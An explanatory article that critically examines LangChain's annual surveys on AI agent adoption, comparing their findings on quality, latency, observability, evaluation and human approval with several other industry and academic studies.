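# LangChain's "State of AI Agents" surveys and Harrison Chase's reading of them

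## Who ran the surveys and who answered them

LangChain, a San Francisco company that makes software for building AI agents, has run a survey about them every year since 2024. An AI agent is, roughly, a program in which a language model works on a task by choosing its own steps and using other software. LangChain asks engineers, product managers and executives whether they have agents in real use, what obstacles they face, and how they keep the agents under control. Each of the first two surveys drew more than 1,300 responses, and in both, respondents named the quality of the agents' work as the main obstacle. Harrison Chase, the company's co-founder and CEO, has since used that result as the basis for an argument about why agents fail.

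### LangChain and what it sells

Chase (2025), in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, dates the first version of LangChain to the autumn of 2022. It was an open-source Python package of perhaps 800 lines, which Chase put online from a personal account a month before ChatGPT came out. It collected patterns Chase had seen people use to connect language models to documents, databases and other programs. Chase and Ankush Gola founded the company in February 2023.

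By that summer developers were complaining that the package was easy to start with but hard to customise, partly because it hid the prompts it sent to the model. LangChain responded with LangGraph, a second open-source tool, launched in early 2024. LangGraph lets developers control which steps an agent can take and what the model receives at each one. They can also make the program wait for a person to approve a sensitive action.

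LangChain makes its money from LangSmith, a suite of paid products that went into beta testing in the summer of 2023. According to Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment*, its main uses are recording what an agent did at every step, comparing the output of different versions, and maintaining agents after release. On 13 November 2026 LangChain announced that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion, up from $1.25 billion a year earlier. CapitalG, a growth fund owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, led the round. The investment will go into LangSmith, which LangChain says more than 7,000 organisations use, according to Dina (2026) in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*.

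LangChain sells remedies for the problems its surveys measure. It asks people whether poor quality holds them back and whether they record and test their agents' behaviour, and its product LangSmith does that recording and testing. The web pages of both reports end with an invitation to try LangSmith. Chase had identified quality as the main problem before the first survey. He recalls that it was the biggest difficulty the founders saw developers facing in 2023, and calls LangSmith "our answer to this problem". The second report's name also matches the company's marketing. In October 2025 Chase was presenting LangSmith as the platform for "agent engineering", and four weeks later LangChain opened the survey that became *State of Agent Engineering*.

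LangChain's commercial interest doesn't make the figures false. A toolmaker has good reasons to find out what its customers struggle with, and a flattering but wrong answer would cost it money. The interest matters most where LangChain made choices, such as which obstacles to list on the form, which safeguards to ask about, and which results to put at the top of the report.

### The terms, by way of a refund request

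Suppose a shop wants software to handle refund requests, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked.

One option is a **workflow**, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance. A language model sorts the message into pricing, returns or refunds. Ordinary code then looks up the order, checks that the purchase is less than thirty days old, and pays or declines the refund. The model may also write the reply. *Workflows and agents*, a page in LangChain's developer documentation, gives nearly the same example of "routing", a standard workflow pattern.

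With an **agent**, the shop gives the model tools, which are functions in other software that it can call: one to search orders, one to look up the refund policy, one to message the customer and one to pay refunds. The model picks each call after seeing the result of the last. It might request a photograph, or find that the customer bought two kettles and look at the second order before paying. LangChain's *State of AI Agents* (2024) defines an agent as a system in which a large language model decides the control flow of an application, meaning which step comes next, and places agents on a spectrum, like the levels of autonomy in self-driving cars. Because the model chooses the steps, an agent can handle cases that no programmer foresaw, but it can also make unforeseen mistakes, such as refunding both kettles.

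The model's **context** is the input it receives at a given step: the shop's instructions, the customer's message, the policy text, the tool descriptions and any tool results so far. If the policy text is last year's, the model can follow it exactly and still refuse a valid claim.

A **trace** is the record of every model call and tool call in one run, in order. When a customer disputes a refusal, an engineer can open the trace and see, for example, that the search returned someone else's order. **Observability** is the broader practice of making an agent's behaviour visible, including through cruder measures, so a shop that only counts refunds per hour has some observability but no traces. LangChain reports the two separately.

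A **guardrail** is a check that blocks or corrects something unwanted. The shop might reject any refund larger than the price paid, whatever the model proposes, or hold back a reply that contains another customer's address. **Tool permissions** limit what the agent can do in other systems. With read-only permission, the agent can look at orders, but a member of staff has to make the payment. A looser setting would let the agent prepare the payment and wait for a person to approve it, which people in the field call having a **human in the loop**.

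**Offline evaluation** takes place before release. The shop collects, say, 200 old requests for which staff know the right outcome, runs the agent on them and counts the matches. It repeats the test after every change to see whether a fix has broken something else. However, the test covers only the kinds of request somebody thought to include. **Online evaluation** means scoring the agent on live requests. Nobody has written down the right answers to those, so the shop has a person review a sample or a second language model grade the replies. This can catch a bad refund, but often only after the agent has paid it.

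In the surveys, an agent is **in production** when real customers or staff rely on it, so a pilot does not count. **Performance quality** covers accuracy, relevance and consistency, as well as whether a reply has the right tone and follows company policy. A refund of the wrong amount and a correct refund with a rude message would both count as quality problems.

It is also unclear how far respondents shared LangChain's idea of an agent. LangChain included its definition in the 2024 report but did not say whether respondents saw it when they filled in the survey. In the second report, it defined "agent engineering" but not "agent". A manager at the shop with the fixed workflow could have reported having an agent in production, and many people in the industry would have agreed that it was one.

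### The editions and the two samples

LangChain has published two reports. *State of AI Agents* is based on answers from "over 1,300 professionals" in 2024. *State of Agent Engineering* is based on a public survey that LangChain ran from 18 November to 2 December 2025, which received 1,340 responses. LangChain opened a third survey in November 2026 for a report planned for 2027 but has not yet published results.

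The exact publication dates of the first two reports are unclear. The first report's web page now shows 12 June 2026, which cannot be the original date because the text treats 2024 as the current year. The second report is undated, but it must have appeared in December 2025, because its survey closed on 2 December and a blogger's digest of the findings, *AI Agent Development Status and Trend Summary* (2025), is dated 27 December.

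The similarly named *LangChain State of AI 2024 Report* (LangChain, 19 December 2024) describes how customers were using LangSmith. Its figures come from product data, not the questionnaire.

The make-up of the two samples, as shares of respondents, was as follows.

| | *State of AI Agents* (2024) | *State of Agent Engineering* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Industry** | | |
| Technology | 60% | 63% |
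| Financial services | 11% | 10% |
| Healthcare | 6% | 6% |
| Education | 5% | 4% |
| Consumer goods | 4% | 3% |
| Manufacturing | not listed | 3% |
| **Company size** | | |
| Under 100 people | 51% | 49% |
| 100 to 2,000 | 22% | 33% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | 11% | 9% |
| Over 10,000 | 16% | 9% |

The typical respondent works in technology, and about half of all respondents work at a firm with fewer than 100 people. The mix of industries barely changed between the two years, but the share of respondents from companies with more than 2,000 staff fell from 27% to 18%, and the share from mid-sized companies grew by half. Large and small firms answered several questions differently in both years, so a change in the overall figures can come partly from a change in who replied.

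Some of the groups are also small. About 120 of the 1,340 respondents (9 per cent) worked at companies with over 10,000 staff, and LangChain's separate remarks about such companies are based on their answers. About 80 respondents worked in healthcare.

### Why 1,340 answers do not settle it

If a survey reaches *n* people at random and a share *p* of them answer yes, the standard margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The true share lies within that margin of the survey's figure 95 times in 100. With 1,340 respondents and an even split, the margin is 2.7 percentage points either way. For the roughly 120 respondents at the largest companies, it is about nine points.

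The formula holds only for a random sample, but LangChain ran a public survey, and people chose whether to take part. If that choice is related to their answers, the results have self-selection bias.

A hypothetical example shows how large the bias from who chooses to reply can be. Suppose 20,000 out of 100,000 companies have agents in production. People who run agents are more interested in a survey about them, so 4% of those companies reply, compared with 1% of the rest. That gives 800 replies from each group, so the survey's estimate of adoption is 50% when the true figure is 20%. With ten times as many companies and the same response rates, there would be 16,000 replies and a margin of error under one point, but the estimate would still be 50%, because more replies reduce random error without reducing this bias.

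LangChain does not say where it advertised its survey, but the audience was probably its own users and followers. This fits the 2025 results. When LangChain asked which agents people used most from day to day, the third most common kind of answer was a custom agent, and many of those respondents were building on LangChain or LangGraph. The *Trend Summary* blogger, an outsider, reasonably inferred that most respondents came from the LangChain ecosystem and probably knew more about agent engineering than the industry average.

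How researchers reach people can considerably change the framework use they find. Towards AI's *The Reality of AI Agents in Production*, a newsletter account of a separate study, reports that 61% of that study's survey respondents used third-party frameworks such as LangChain, and that the teams interviewed in depth differed from them.

Self-selection could distort the adoption figure most, but it could also distort the ranking of obstacles. A company whose lawyers vetoed agents early on has nobody reading about tracing tools, so its obstacle goes uncounted. Somebody whose refund agent keeps paying the wrong amount has good reason to look for such tools and may well come across the survey that way. Both effects would move quality up the list. By how much is unknown, though they seem unlikely to explain the whole result. The safest reading is that the ranking describes people who are already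 building agents, many of them with LangChain's own software.

Docker, which also sells tools to developers, was more open about the same problem. Its *The State of Agentic AI Report* notes beside the adoption figure that Docker deliberately sampled technical practitioners, so the figure may look high compared with the broader market. LangChain includes no such caution in either of its reports.

### What the reports leave out

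The methodology note in the 2024 report includes only breakdowns by industry and company size. The 2025 note adds the survey dates and the exact number of responses. Neither includes a response rate. A survey open to anyone has no list of invited people from which to calculate one, but LangChain could have reported how many people opened the form and how many finished it.

LangChain has not released the raw answers or the full questionnaires, and at least one question changed between the editions. In 2025 respondents could choose only one primary use for their agents. In 2024 the shares for the three most popular uses add up to well over 100%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one. Without both questionnaires, readers cannot tell which other differences between the years come from changes in wording.

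LangChain also does not break the respondents down by country or by job. The lack of a breakdown by job is the bigger problem, because an engineer who debugs an agent and an executive who approved its budget may see quite different obstacles, and the sample includes both in unknown proportions. LangChain gives the same observability figure once as a share of "respondents" and once as a share of "organizations". The two would match only if each organisation had sent in one answer. LangChain does not mention any check for colleagues who replied separately, so five engineers at one bank could count as five organisations.

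## What respondents said in 2024 and 2025

The two surveys are hard to compare because LangChain published rankings without percentages for several of the 2024 questions, and in 2025 it published nothing on agents' permissions.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents in production** | 51% | 57.3% |
| Highest rate by company size | 63% (100 to 2,000 people) | 67% (over 10,000 people) |
| In production or planned | 89% in technology, 90% elsewhere | 87.7% |
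| **Biggest barrier** | Quality, over twice cost or safety | Quality 32%, latency 20% |
| Firms under 100 people | Quality 45.8%, cost 22.4% | no figures |
| Firms over 2,000 people | Quality first, safety prominent | Quality first, security 24.9% |
| **Observability** | Top control, no figure | 89%; detailed tracing 62% |
| Offline evaluation | 39.8% | 52.4% |
| Online evaluation | 32.5% | 37.3% |
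| Human review of outputs | Write-in answers only | 59.8% of those who evaluate |
| Grading by a language model | no figure | 53.3% of those who evaluate |
| **Tool permissions** | Mostly read-only or human approval | no result |

Some claims about the surveys match neither report. Cross (2026), in *LangGraph Powers Graph-Based AI Agent Wins*, says the second survey found that most production teams had adopted graph-based architectures, the kind of design that LangChain's LangGraph supports. LangChain's report contains no such result. Another article, *LangChain Agents Go Mainstream*, gives the correct adoption figure but says the data was published in April 2026, about four months too late.

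### Adoption

The share of respondents with agents in production rose by 6.3 percentage points, which LangChain calls "clear growth". The rise may partly reflect who responded, because people chose whether to take part and the mix of companies changed. If both samples were random, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the rise, since it could produce a gap of only up to about 3.8 points.

In 2024, mid-sized firms (100 to 2,000 people) were the most likely to have adopted agents. Their share of the sample grew from 22% that year to 33% in 2025. That shift alone would raise the survey's adoption rate, even if no company had changed what it does, and a short calculation gives the size of the effect.

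Mid-sized firms contributed 0.22 × 63 = 13.9 points of the 51% in 2024. The other 78% of respondents contributed the remaining 37.1 points, so their own rate was 37.1 ÷ 0.78, or about 47.6%. Now hold both rates fixed and apply the 2025 mix:

0.33 × 63% + 0.67 × 47.6% ≈ 52.7%

The new mix alone would have raised the figure from 51% to 52.7%, leaving about 4.6 points of the rise unexplained.

This correction treats the smallest and largest firms as one group with one rate, although the largest made up less of that group in 2025. LangChain did not give separate 2024 rates for them. The result is not very sensitive to this: the effect of the mix would be 2.3 points if firms with more than 2,000 people had a rate of 40% in 2024, and 1.1 points if they had a rate of 55%. The correction also assumes, less safely, that the mid-sized firms that replied in 2025 resembled those that replied in 2024.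 The respondents may have differed in ways that company size doesn't capture, such as how many of them already used LangChain's products. Some people may also have started using the word "agent" for systems they would have called something else a year before. The 4.6 points are what remains after this one correction, and real growth could be smaller or larger.

LangChain counted planned agents differently in the two years, so the 78% reported in 2024 and the 30.4% in 2025 are not directly comparable. In 2024, 78% of respondents had active plans to put an agent into production. Many of them must already have had one running, since 51% of respondents had agents in production and the two figures add up to more than 100%. In 2025, 57.3% had an agent in production and a separate 30.4% were developing one. Together these groups make up 87.7%, slightly below the 2024 share who either had agents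 in production or planned to, which was 89% in technology and 90% in other industries. On that measure interest did not grow, though it had little room to grow among people who answer surveys about agents. A larger share of those interested had put an agent into production.

LangChain's finding about company size also changed. Under the heading "Large enterprises are leading adoption", the 2025 report compares firms of over 10,000 people, at 67%, with firms of under 100, at 50%. It gives no rate for mid-sized firms, but the other figures imply one. The smallest firms contributed 24.5 points of the overall 57.3%, and the largest about 6. That leaves 26.8 points for the 42% of respondents at mid-sized firms, a rate of about 64%. The largest firms therefore lead mid-sized ones by around three points, which is well within the margin of error because so few respondents worked at the largest firms.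 The data support a narrower claim, that agents were less common at the smallest firms. They also suggest that adoption at mid-sized firms had hardly changed since 2024, when it was 63%, though the 2024 figure excludes firms of 2,000 to 10,000 people and the 2025 figure includes them.

### The biggest limitation

In 2024, LangChain asked respondents, "What is your biggest limitation of putting more agents in production?" The top answer was performance quality, which LangChain called "more than twice as significant as other factors like cost and safety". In *How to think about agent frameworks*, Chase (2025) quotes the same question and says quality was the top answer "by far". LangChain wrote out percentages only for companies with fewer than 100 people, where 45.8% named quality and 22.4% named cost, the runner-up.

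Quality was again the most common answer in 2025, at 32%. LangChain presents this as consistent with 2024, which is true of the ranking, but the share has probably fallen. Small firms supplied 51% of the 2024 respondents, and those who named quality made up 23.4% of the whole sample. For the overall share to have been as low as 32% that year, only about 18% of respondents at larger companies could have named quality. That is possible, but hard to reconcile with LangChain's remark that quality was top of mind at enterprises too.

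A fall could mean that agents had improved. It could also mean that the 2025 survey listed more obstacles, since the extra options would have drawn answers away from quality even if nobody's opinion had changed. LangChain hasn't published either year's list. It also describes the 2025 result in two ways, saying in one place that 32% cited quality as "a top barrier" and in another that quality was their "primary blocker". The second description fits the 2024 question better.

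Latency, the time an agent takes to respond, was second in 2025 with 20%. LangChain attributes this to a move into customer-facing work, where people are waiting for a reply, and to the extra time that more capable, multi-step agents need. The explanation is plausible, but the surveys are weak evidence for the move. Customer service was the most common primary use in 2025, at 26.5%, just ahead of research and data analysis at 24.4%. It was third in 2024, at 45.8%, but LangChain had asked a different question that year: "In your opinion, which tasks are agents best suited to perform today?" An engineer could think agents are best suited to summarising research while building one for customer service. The change in rank may reflect a change in what companies did, or only the difference between the two questions.

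Cost ranked lower than before, which LangChain attributes to cheaper models and better efficiency. LangChain gives no percentage for cost, but it must have been below 20% because it ranked behind latency.

### What the ranking hides about safety

In 2025, security ranked second among respondents at firms with more than 2,000 people, with 24.9% (roughly 60 of 240), ahead of latency. In 2024, LangChain had noted that "safety" worried larger companies because they have to follow regulations and be careful with client data. That sounds much like security, but it is unclear whether the two surveys offered the same option.

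Neither year's ranking shows that safety matters little to the respondents who chose something else, because a question about the biggest limitation records only each person's first choice. If 100 people all rated quality 9 out of 10 as an obstacle and safety 8, LangChain's question would produce 100% for quality and 0% for safety. The result would be the same if they had all rated safety 1. To tell the two cases apart, LangChain would have had to ask for ratings or let people name every obstacle they considered serious.

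The question was also about what limits deployment, so the answers may leave out dangers that people have already dealt with by limiting the agent. If the shop with the refund requests lets its agent read orders but not pay anyone, the manager has little reason to name safety as the obstacle. The manager may well complain that the agent misreads the refund policy, which would count as a quality problem, even though worry about wrong payments decided how the shop built the whole system. Timing can have a similar effect, because a team whose prototype still gives wrong answers may not have reached the security review where other objections would come up.

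Quality also had an advantage in the count because it combines several complaints. If the form had listed wrong facts, inconsistent answers, and breaches of tone or policy separately, and the 32% had divided evenly among them, each would have received under 11%, and latency would have ranked first at 20%. The real split is unknown. In their write-in answers on quality, respondents at companies with over 10,000 people mentioned hallucinations (false statements made up by a model) and inconsistent outputs most, and many described trouble managing context, but LangChain did not publish counts.

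Some quality problems are also safety problems. LangChain counts an agent's failure to follow policy as poor quality, but an agent that pays a thousand refunds overnight against a shop's rules could also do the shop serious financial harm.

The write-in answers from 2024 include obstacles that may not have been on the list. People said they lacked the technical knowledge to build agents for their purposes and the time to debug and test them. Several engineers struggled to explain an agent's behaviour to colleagues elsewhere in the company. A manager who cannot find out why an agent did something may block it, and the engineer filling in the survey could record this as a quality problem, a safety problem or neither.

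### Watching and testing agents

In 2024, LangChain asked, "What kind of controls do you have in place for agents?" Tracing and observability tools were the most common answer, and most companies also used guardrails. Small companies focused on tracing, while those with more than 2,000 people tended to combine guardrails with offline evaluation to catch faults before customers saw them. Among respondents who had controls in production, 51% of those in technology used two or more methods, compared with 39% in other industries. LangChain takes this as a sign that technology companies may be further along in building reliable agents, though the number of methods doesn't show how well they work.

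Offline evaluation rose by 12.6 points from 2024 to 2025, and online evaluation rose by 4.8. Part of the increase may again come from how the questions were organized. In 2024 LangChain discussed evaluation among the answers about controls in general. The 2025 results include a separate category for people who did not evaluate, which suggests a question on evaluation alone. People tend to report more of an activity when a question is specifically about it.

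LangChain's headline from these results is the gap between observability, at 89%, and evaluation, at 52%. LangChain's *Evaluating AI Agents at the Run, Trace, and Thread Level* repeats the figures and concludes that tools for seeing what agents do have outpaced tools for judging whether they do it well. LangChain sells evaluation tools, and a wide gap strengthens the case for buying them. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the 89% includes any form of observability, while the 52% includes only offline evaluation. Since 29.5% of respondents did no evaluation, 70.5% did some, and using that figure halves the gap, from 37 points to 18.5. A stricter comparison, between detailed tracing at 62% and offline evaluation at 52.4%, leaves a gap of less than ten points.

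These overall figures include people who had only a prototype. For oversight, the answers of respondents with agents in production are more telling:

| | All respondents | Agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Any observability | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed tracing | 62% | 71.5% |
| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

More than a quarter of respondents with live agents had no detailed tracing, nearly a quarter did no evaluation, and over half did not evaluate their agents in live use. The industry as a whole probably does less tracing and evaluation, given who chose to answer.

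Respondents who evaluated their agents mostly used human review (59.8%), a language model as a judge (53.3%), or both. LangChain describes human review as a way to get depth and model judging as a way to get breadth, since a model can grade far more replies than a person can read. Few respondents used older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words or phrases an output shares with a reference text and are of little use when many different replies would be acceptable.

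The two percentages apply only to respondents who ran evaluations. Of all respondents, about 42% used human review and 38% used model grading.

### Approving what an agent does

LangChain's 2025 survey reports human review as a method of evaluation, so the 59.8% is not the share of companies that keep a human in the loop. At the refund shop, a member of staff might read fifty of the week's replies each Friday, after the agent has paid the refunds, whereas approval would come before the payment.

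Chase makes a similar distinction between a human in the loop, who steps in during a run, and what LangChain calls "human-on-the-loop". In the second, a person inspects the agent's steps afterwards and can go back to an earlier step, change something and rerun the agent from there. A rerun can produce a better answer, but it does not in itself undo the first run's effects on the outside world.

The only survey evidence on approval is from 2024, when LangChain asked, "What kind of tool permissions does your agent have?" Very few respondents let their agents read, write and delete freely. Most teams either gave them read-only access or required a person's approval for more significant actions such as writing and deleting. Companies with more than 2,000 people leaned heavily towards read-only access. LangChain's text gives no percentages and groups the two cautious options together, although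 they offer different protection. Read-only access prevents the agent from making a wrong payment, while an approval step depends on the attention of a person who may have two hundred requests waiting.

The published 2025 results don't cover tool permissions or the approval of actions. LangChain may have dropped the question, or asked it and left out the answers. The two surveys therefore can't show whether companies gave their agents more freedom in 2025 than in 2024. Customer service was the leading use in 2025, but the results don't include how many of those agents could issue a refund or change an account without a person's approval.

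## What studies using other methods found

The best evidence on how much freedom companies gave their agents in 2025 comes from a study done outside LangChain, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which combined interviews with an online survey. The researchers, from Berkeley and four other institutions, interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each between April and November 2025. Their 47-question survey drew 306 valid responses, and the main analysis uses the 86 that described a system in production or in a pilot. Dividing 86 by 306 doesn't give an adoption rate, because only 111 respondents reported their system's stage.

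This sample is not random either. The researchers began with contacts at large technology companies and advertised the survey at Berkeley events and on social media. But they reached people outside LangChain's audience and could ask the interviewed teams to explain their answers.

### Reliability and control in working systems

Pan and colleagues call reliability the main challenge in developing agents, much like LangChain's result on quality, but their survey evidence for this is thin. All the questions were optional, and only 29 people with deployed systems ranked the challenges. Eleven of them (38%) put "core technical performance" first. That category covers reliability, speed, growth in use and limits on computing power, so it merges quality and latency, which LangChain counted separately. The form also asked people to sort the categories by importance rather than asking what holds them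 back.

The interviews are more convincing. Seven teams lacked adequate tests and relied on experts to check outputs while they built them. Five found that mistakes became more common as tasks grew more complex, and five had trouble fitting the agent into old systems with strict security and compliance rules.

The interviewed teams generally put correctness ahead of security, partly because they had already limited what their agents could do. Six teams kept their agents read-only. Three ran them in a sandbox, a separate environment where mistakes cannot damage the live system. One agent diagnoses faults in computer systems and proposes repairs, but an engineer has to make them. These limits support the suspicion that LangChain's ranking understates the importance of safety.

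Sixteen of the 20 teams used fixed workflows. In an insurance system, for example, the agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the order. Under LangChain's 2024 definition, in which the model decides what comes next, such a system would be well towards the workflow end of the spectrum.

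In the survey, 68% of 60 deployed systems could take at most ten steps before they needed input from a user, and 47% could take at most four. Pan and colleagues describe this as human intervention, but the "user" in the question could be a customer or even another program. If the refund agent looks up an order, reads the policy, pays the customer, sends a message and then waits for a reply, it has taken four steps and would fall into the most restricted group, even though no member of staff saw the payment. The figures show that most runs were short, but they are weaker evidence about who approved the actions.

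The two surveys found broadly similar evaluation practices. Among the 31 people who answered Pan and colleagues, 74% used human checking, the most common method, and 52% used a language model for grading. Among LangChain's respondents who evaluate, the figures were 59.8% and 53.3%. The difference in human checking is within the margin of error for such a small group, and Pan and colleagues defined it broadly enough to include users checking citations.

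The interviewed teams reported less formal testing than LangChain's respondents did. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a prepared set of tasks with expected answers, while just over half of LangChain's respondents reported offline evaluation. The difference may be because LangChain's respondents counted looser tests, or because people who follow a company that sells testing tools test more.

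The difference in software was larger still. Seventeen of the 20 teams had built their agents without a third-party framework, though 61% of the survey respondents used one, most often LangChain's. Two teams had started with a framework and abandoned it before release. Teams avoided frameworks because they wanted to connect agents to their own systems more freely, found the basic loop easy to write themselves, or worked under security policies that banned some outside code. LangChain's surveys probably reach few such teams. These teams also struggled with reliability, so LangChain's main finding is less likely to be just a product of whom it asked.

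### Whether agents are too slow

Latency was the second most common obstacle in LangChain's 2025 survey, at 20%. Yet Pan and colleagues had answers about response time for 53 systems, and 66% of those could take minutes or longer to respond.

The two results are compatible because the questions differ. Pan and colleagues asked for the longest acceptable wait, and a team that allows five minutes still has a problem if its agent takes twenty. They also asked how much of a problem the actual delay was. Of the 27 people who answered, four (14.8%) said it was serious enough to block release or to be the first thing to fix afterwards, and 16 called it a marginal problem. The margin of error on 14.8% is about 13 points, so this result is consistent with LangChain's 20%.

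How much latency matters also depends on the type of work. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background, and some processed requests overnight. A clinician who would otherwise spend an hour on an insurance approval can wait five minutes for a draft, but a caller can't wait that long for a voice agent to reply. Latency was the main challenge for the two teams building voice agents. About half of the surveyed systems served a company's own employees, while customer service was the leading use among LangChain's respondents.

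The answers on latency barely changed when Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems, which suggests that the result wasn't caused by slow agents failing before release and dropping out of the analysis. How heavily agents are used may explain more. In Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), a survey of engineering leaders, cost was the main concern for small deployments, while latency and reliability were the main concerns for heavily used agents.

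### Why adoption figures range from 5% to 57%

Cleanlab, which sells tools for making AI output more reliable, found in August 2025 that 95 of its 1,837 respondents (5.2%) had agents in production. LangChain's figure about three months later was 57.3%.

Part of the gap comes from how the surveys define production. Cleanlab excluded pilots and required agents to be handling thousands of real interactions. LangChain published no such threshold, so a company whose agent answers forty customers a week could count. The difference in definition would explain the whole gap only if about one in eleven of LangChain's respondents with agents in production met Cleanlab's standard.

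Recruitment also matters. If 5.2% were the true rate and both surveys used the same definition, companies with agents would have to be about 25 times as likely as others to answer LangChain's survey. That seems too large for self-selection alone, but the two causes multiply. Suppose a third of LangChain's production respondents, or 19.1% of its sample, met Cleanlab's standard. The necessary ratio of response rates is then

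(19.1 ÷ 80.9) ÷ (95 ÷ 1,742) ≈ 4.3

A fourfold difference is quite believable for a survey that a toolmaker opens to the public. But the one-third is an assumption, and Cleanlab's figure could also be wrong, since the company doesn't explain how it found its 1,837 respondents. Cleanlab also benefits from a low figure, because it advises readers to invest early in "reliability layers".

Other surveys fall between the two or measure something else. In the *Fortune* article *HBR: Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents to handle core business processes*, Lichtenberg (2025) reported on a survey by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services of 603 business and technology leaders. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey. For *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, the AI company Anthropic and the research firm Material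 surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in the United States.

| Survey | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanlab, August 2025 | Live agents with thousands of real interactions | 5% |
| Harvard survey in Lichtenberg, July 2025 | Agentic AI "fully deployed" | 9% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026, smaller organisations | Scaling agents | 22% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026, revenue over $1 billion | Scaling agents | 40% |
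| Anthropic, late 2025 | Agents used for multi-stage workflows | 57% |
| LangChain, late 2025 | Agents in production | 57.3% |

The last two figures measure different things and match by coincidence. McKinsey's figure for large organisations rose from 27% a year earlier, while the figure for smaller ones stayed flat. That fits LangChain's finding that agents were least common at the smallest firms, though McKinsey divides companies by revenue and LangChain by number of employees.

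### Surveys of leaders that put other obstacles first

In the Harvard survey, 31% of leaders named cybersecurity and privacy as a main challenge, according to Lichtenberg. Another 23% named the quality of data output, and 22% each named unready business processes and limits in technology infrastructure. The sponsors were Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing, and Workato, which sells software for connecting and automating business systems. As a remedy, the report suggests a governed layer that connects a company's applications and data, which is close to what Workato sells.

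Anthropic found that 46% of respondents had trouble integrating agents with existing systems, 43% named the cost of implementation, and 42% named access to data and its quality. In its heading, Anthropic calls data quality and integration the biggest barriers, although cost ranked slightly above data. Anthropic sells the models that many agents run on, and its findings do not include the quality of agents' output among the obstacles. Respondents could not have made output quality the top obstacle if the form did not offer it as an answer.

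Both of these surveys seem to have let people name several obstacles; the top three shares in Anthropic's add up to 131%. LangChain's respondents each gave only one answer, so its 32% for quality isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 46% for integration.

The surveys also had different kinds of respondents. Only 9% of organisations in the Harvard survey had fully deployed agents, so many of the leaders were probably describing risks they expected. Executives deciding whether to connect an agent to customer records have reason to think first about a leak, whereas engineers with a working prototype have already seen it give wrong answers. Security was also a more prominent concern at the larger companies in LangChain's sample, which suggests that the surveys' findings differ less than their headlines.

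Some respondents may describe the same fault differently because they have different jobs. If the refund agent can't read the shop's current order system, it will refuse valid claims. The engineer might report poor quality, the head of IT an integration problem, and the data manager bad data. LangChain's label describes the agent's output, while two of Anthropic's describe possible causes.

Cleanlab's 95 respondents all had agents in live use, and their complaints were closer to those in LangChain's surveys. Fewer than one in three were satisfied with their tools for observability and guardrails. LangChain found that 94% of respondents with agents in production had some observability, so having the tools didn't mean people were happy with them. Only 5% of Cleanlab's respondents named accurate tool calling as a top technical challenge. Cleanlab treats this as proof of immaturity, arguing that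 most agents weren't yet doing demanding work, but it could equally mean that tool calling had become fairly dependable.

Constant change was another difficulty. In Cleanlab's survey, 70% of regulated companies rebuilt the software around their agents at least every three months, compared with 41% of unregulated ones. Pan and colleagues heard that a newer model could break an agent with instructions and tests fitted to the old one, so some teams kept both models running. LangChain's published obstacles don't include this upkeep.

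### What usage records add

LangSmith, LangChain's monitoring product, records what a program does in each run as a trace, so its data don't depend on what people remember or how they define an agent. In December 2024, LangChain reported that 21.9% of traces included a tool call, up from 0.5% in 2023. The average trace had grown from 2.8 steps to 7.7, where a step is one operation such as calling a model or searching documents. Calls to a language model rose only from 1.1 to 1.4 per trace.

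Those averages suggest most of the recorded programs were not agents in LangChain's sense. An agent that calls a tool and then decides what to do with the result needs at least two model calls. If every trace had at least one model call, an average of 1.4 means at most 40% had two or more. Nearly all the growth in steps came from operations other than model calls, which fits the fixed workflows that Pan and colleagues found a year later.

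In the same year, 51% of LangChain's survey respondents said they had agents in production. Both figures can be right, because the survey counts people and LangSmith counts runs. A company that runs one agent and a thousand simple document searches a day would answer yes to the survey but add mostly simple traces to LangSmith.

LangSmith also recorded how many runs people had annotated. That number grew 18-fold in a year, in line with overall use of the product, so there was no sign that people were reviewing a larger share of runs.

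LangChain does not appear to have updated these figures. The nearest equivalent for 2026 is *State of AI Engineering* by Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. The report uses records from more than a thousand Datadog customers. It found agent frameworks in the code of almost 18% of organisations at the start of 2026, about twice the share a year earlier. This is far below the 61% in Pan and colleagues' survey, perhaps because Datadog's total includes organisations that weren't building agents. Datadog acknowledges that its customers differ from the wider market and use cloud services more.

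Datadog also found errors in calls to language models, a problem that the questionnaires barely cover. In February 2026, 5% of calls returned an error, and 60% of those errors occurred because the customer had exceeded the provider's limit on requests. In March, the error rate was 2%, and these limits caused almost a third of the errors. Datadog's records measure failed calls precisely, but they miss most of what LangChain means by poor quality. For example, the refund agent could reject a valid claim even if every call succeeded.

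Records are more useful on human approval, where the questionnaires are weak. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked organisations with autonomous agents whether they let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the share fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Company policy rarely changes that fast, so the drop more likely reflects a change in who responded. The question also combines what companies do with what they plan.

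Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through the company's Claude models and used Claude to classify them. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%).

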